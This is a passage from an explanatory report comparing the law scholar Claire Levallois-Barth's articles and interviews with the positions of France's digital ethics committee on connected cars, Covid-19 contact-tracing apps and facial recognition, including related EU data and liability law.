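It also casts some doubt on Levallois-Barth and Keller's conclusion that facial recognition in Biomem falls under the GDPR's exemption for household activities because the passenger keeps control of the biometric data. The CNIL now accepts the exemption for a supplier only if the user starts the processing, controls it and alone benefits from it, in a closed environment where the supplier can no longer touch the data. When a consultation participant asked about manufacturers' duties in such cases, the CNIL (2026) referred to this test. Biomem might not pass it because, although it compares faces inside the car, it then sends a certificate to the video service.

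Two EU laws have also changed the law in this area since the opinion. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, owners and renters of a connected car can obtain the data generated by their use and have the manufacturer send it to a repairer or an insurer. This could help a driver who had rented the car in the crash example, if the manufacturer can readily obtain the record.

The other is the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It answers one of the annex's questions by treating software as a product, so its developer can be liable alongside the car manufacturer. Judges can also order a company to disclose evidence and, in some technically difficult cases, presume that the product was defective. This should help insurers that have compensated victims recover the money. The directive applies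 only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so cars already on sale stay under the old rules.

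## Public statements by Levallois-Barth and by the committee

Levallois-Barth's own articles and interviews are easier to attribute than Opinion 2, but readers may still wonder whether she was speaking for the committee.

The committee is responsible for every text it adopted, whoever drafted it. Individual members sometimes spoke for it, for example when rapporteurs presented an opinion. At other times a member spoke only as a scholar, and the organisers mentioned the committee in her biography. That mention is background on her experience and doesn't make her views the committee's.

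Levallois-Barth is not known to have spoken or written in the committee's name. The organisers of a December 2021 conference mentioned her membership in her biography. In 2020 she co-wrote two articles on the pandemic and gave an interview on facial recognition, none of which mentions the committee.

### The conference of December 2021

The conference on the ethics of automated vehicles took place on 14 December 2021, at Sorbonne University in Paris and online. Her VP-IP chair organised it with the chair on connected cars, C3S, in partnership with the committee and the university. According to the VP-IP chair, the programme ran for two and a quarter hours.

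Catherine Tessier and Raja Chatila, the rapporteurs, had forty minutes to present Opinion 2. Xavier Delache, of the Ministry of Ecological Transition, then had twenty minutes to present the government's strategy on automated road transport. The organisers kept the last hour for a debate between members of the working group and the public.

The rapporteurs were clearly speaking for the committee when they presented its opinion. Statements made in the debate are harder to classify, because a member answering a question from the audience may be explaining what the group meant or giving a personal view. In either case, the plenary has not approved the answer.

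The organisers listed Levallois-Barth as one of six speakers but did not schedule a presentation by her. Tessier, Chatila and Delache had the only two slots with named speakers. The other three were Levallois-Barth, Claude Kirchner, who directed the committee, and Guillaume Duc, who co-led the C3S chair. Each represented one of the organisers or partners, so they probably gave the opening remarks. As a member of the working group, Levallois-Barth could also have taken part in the debate. The C3S chair published a video with timestamps for the two presentations but none for the debate, and attributed no opinion to her in its written account.

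Of her two official profiles, one lists her as a professor and the other as a lecturer. The organisers used both titles in a single programme entry, with "Professor of Law" in the heading and "lecturer and researcher in law" just below, so the difference is more likely due to loose translation than to a promotion.

### The committee on contact tracing

Covid-19 allows a better comparison, because in the spring of 2020 Levallois-Barth and the committee both wrote about the digital tracking of people. She was not in the working groups for the committee's texts on the subject.

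The CNPEN published its first bulletin on 7 April, three weeks into France's first lockdown. Half of the bulletin is about tracking, and it lists ten possible sources of data, including phone locations, bank cards, street cameras, electricity consumption and connected thermometers.

The committee compared compulsory and voluntary tracking. A government could defend compulsion on the grounds of the emergency and the need to reach more people, but people might respond by disconnecting when they went out. Voluntary tracking avoids this problem, but it may shift responsibility from the community to the individual, and social pressure or "nudging" may leave people with little real choice. In April the committee did not choose between the two, and recommended only that the authorities guarantee free and informed consent if tracking was voluntary.

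It was firmer about time limits. It called for the law to set a strict end date for any tracking, with no automatic renewal, and for individual tracking to end automatically on that date. Its reason was that governments' exceptional measures have often become ordinary law. It also called for the authorities to collect as little data as possible, prefer methods such as storage on the user's own device, and let people report errors and appeal.

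The committee saw no need to rewrite data protection law for the crisis. It pointed to Article 23 of the GDPR, which already lets countries restrict some data protection rights by law, for reasons including public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It also pointed to a similar rule in the EU's directive on electronic communications. It feared that a hasty reform would do lasting damage to basic values.

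Three weeks later, the committee went from setting conditions for a contact-tracing app to supporting one. In a communiqué of 29 April, it insisted on the importance of an app under "sovereign" control, meaning that public authorities could guarantee control of it to French or European citizens, provided that the app's ethical qualities were first assessed independently. Its main argument was that people would otherwise download whatever apps they found, with no ethical guarantees or democratic oversight. This is a reasonable argument for a public app, but it assumes that many people would want a tracing app.

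The government formally asked for the committee's advice only the next day, 30 April, after the committee had backed an app in principle. The committee published its opinion on 14 May.

In an annex to the opinion, the committee explains how such apps work. When two people meet, their phones exchange pseudonyms over a short-range radio link. In the method the committee calls "centralised", a server records which pseudonyms have been in contact. If one person falls ill, she reports her pseudonym to the server, which notifies the other person's phone the next time it connects. France's planned app, StopCovid, used this method. In a "decentralised" system, each phone keeps its own list of the pseudonyms it has received. The sick person's pseudonym is sent to every phone, and each phone checks its list for a match.

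Neither method requires people to give their names to strangers. The committee pointed out that the decentralised method makes more information public, since every phone receives the pseudonyms of infected people. In the annex, it was less explicit about the drawback of the centralised method, which is that whoever runs the server might try to work out who meets whom. Elsewhere in the opinion, it acknowledged that contacts can reveal a person's private, professional and political relations.

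The group heard seven people for this opinion, including Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, the research institute leading the development of StopCovid. Kirchner had once been Inria's scientific director. None of the seven came from the CNIL, though the committee had cited the CNIL's advice on StopCovid in its communiqué.

The committee now called voluntary use indispensable, though it accepted that this could make an app less effective. It said that people who refused the app should face no negative consequences, and that nobody should make it a condition for getting a job or medical care. The committee also ruled out rewards for users and wanted children under 15 to decide jointly with their parents. It said people had to be able to switch the app off, uninstall it and have their data erased.

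Much of the opinion is about two databases that health workers were already using. SI-DEP collected test results, and Contact Covid held the names of patients and their close contacts. The committee thought an app could fill gaps in this system, since patients forget people or can't identify strangers they sat next to on a train. But users might lose their anonymity if the app were linked to these databases. The committee also wrote that people tend to fear a machine and trust a human tracer, even when the tracer's questions are more intrusive.

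### Her articles on the same subject

Claire Levallois-Barth's author page on I'MTech, the online magazine of Institut Mines-Télécom, lists eight pieces. Two are about the pandemic and, according to I'MTech, first appeared in the VP-IP chair's newsletter in April and September 2020.

She wrote the first, I'MTech's *Health crisis, state of emergency* (2020), with four colleagues from the chair: a computer scientist, an economist, a philosopher and a specialist in European affairs. They signed it with their university posts and their roles in the chair. They referred readers to the CNIL and two European data protection bodies for guidance on tracking, but not to the pilot committee.

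The five authors agreed with the committee on the main safeguards. They wanted the least intrusive solutions possible and thought exceptional measures should end with the crisis. Like the committee, they feared that temporary measures would become permanent. They cited the Patriot Act in the United States and France's state of emergency, while the committee had mentioned only "numerous examples" in history.

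Both texts list necessity, proportionality, transparency and "loyalty", in that order, among the principles that any measure must respect. ("Loyalty" is a literal translation of *loyauté*, which the English GDPR calls "fairness".) As a member, Levallois-Barth may well have read the committee's bulletin, but the newsletter gives only the month, so it is unclear which text came first. All four principles are also standard in European law on data protection and fundamental rights, so a data protection lawyer could have listed them without either text.

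The article differs from the bulletin mostly in its subject. Levallois-Barth and her colleagues were at least as worried about the companies that suddenly carried people's work and private conversations. They wrote that firms that had ignored the GDPR before the pandemic had not changed their practices. They named products including Discord, which some critics had called "spyware", and Zoom, which had reportedly shared information about users with Facebook. The committee also raised the security of online communication in its bulletin, but named no such service.

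The article covers tracing apps only briefly. It says they need special attention, but it does not discuss whether using one should be voluntary or how long the authorities might keep the data, and it does not mention Article 23. The committee's texts contain much more practical advice for anyone designing StopCovid.

Levallois-Barth wrote the second article, the VP-IP Chair's *COVID-19* (2020), with Ivan Meseguer, one of her co-authors in April. They signed it as co-founders of the chair. The Prime Minister, Jean Castex, had already said on 26 August that StopCovid had not achieved the desired results, perhaps because of poor communication. Levallois-Barth and Meseguer counted 33 such apps around the world and called their success questionable. They thought the money and effort that had gone into StopCovid did not help the case for it.

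They nevertheless thought it "perfectly reasonable" that governments had considered tracing apps. They explicitly set aside the arguments for and against the apps, including the choice between centralised and decentralised designs, and focused on the public debate. They thought people had finally begun to discuss digital technology in a rational and democratic way, asking who holds the data, whether the source code is open and how far a country should depend on Google or Apple.

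In its May opinion, the committee advised the government on how to build and supervise an app, while in this article Levallois-Barth and Meseguer looked back on how France had argued about one. The two texts overlap on public debate, since the committee had asked for clear information for everyone and for an oversight body that included members of parliament and civil society. Levallois-Barth and Meseguer could have cited these requests as an example of the debate they admired, but they discussed only the CNIL's opinions.

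Their conclusion is rather optimistic. They wrote that the progress in public debate "can be factually demonstrated", but they offered no survey or comparison with earlier debates, and for evidence mainly referred readers to the chair's own posts on Twitter. People's discussion of source code and data storage shows that technical questions had reached a wider public, but not that the discussion was better or that it changed what the government did.

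### Her interview on facial recognition

Levallois-Barth explained the law to the journalist Antonin Counillon in an interview for I'MTech's *Facial recognition*, apparently from the second half of 2020. The magazine introduced her as a legal researcher at Télécom Paris and coordinator of the chair.

She said that under the GDPR, organisations may not process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's express consent. Even then, the processing must be strictly necessary and proportionate. Her example was a regional government's plan to try facial recognition at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, which the CNIL found disproportionate.

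Levallois-Barth had few legal worries about authentication but more about identification. She described shops that follow a customer's face from shelf to shelf without learning the customer's name. Advertisers defend this by saying they quickly anonymise the data, but the customer usually doesn't know it is happening.

Levallois-Barth did not want to ban the technology. She thought the police could find it very useful at a particular protest where they expected armed people, but she objected to constant use across a whole region to prevent shoplifting. The committee took a similar case-by-case approach three years later in Opinion 8, though she was not in the working group. This approach is also common among data protection lawyers, because the proportionality test requires them to assess each use separately.

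Late in the interview she asked whether an accumulation of devices was gradually changing society. People know about the cameras in their streets, she said, but not about functions that operators add later, such as recognising faces or behaviour. She considered this an "essentially political problem" that legal safeguards could not settle. The committee made a similar argument about cars in Opinion 2. Her working group was already preparing that opinion by then, so she may have brought the idea to the group or taken it from the discussions there.
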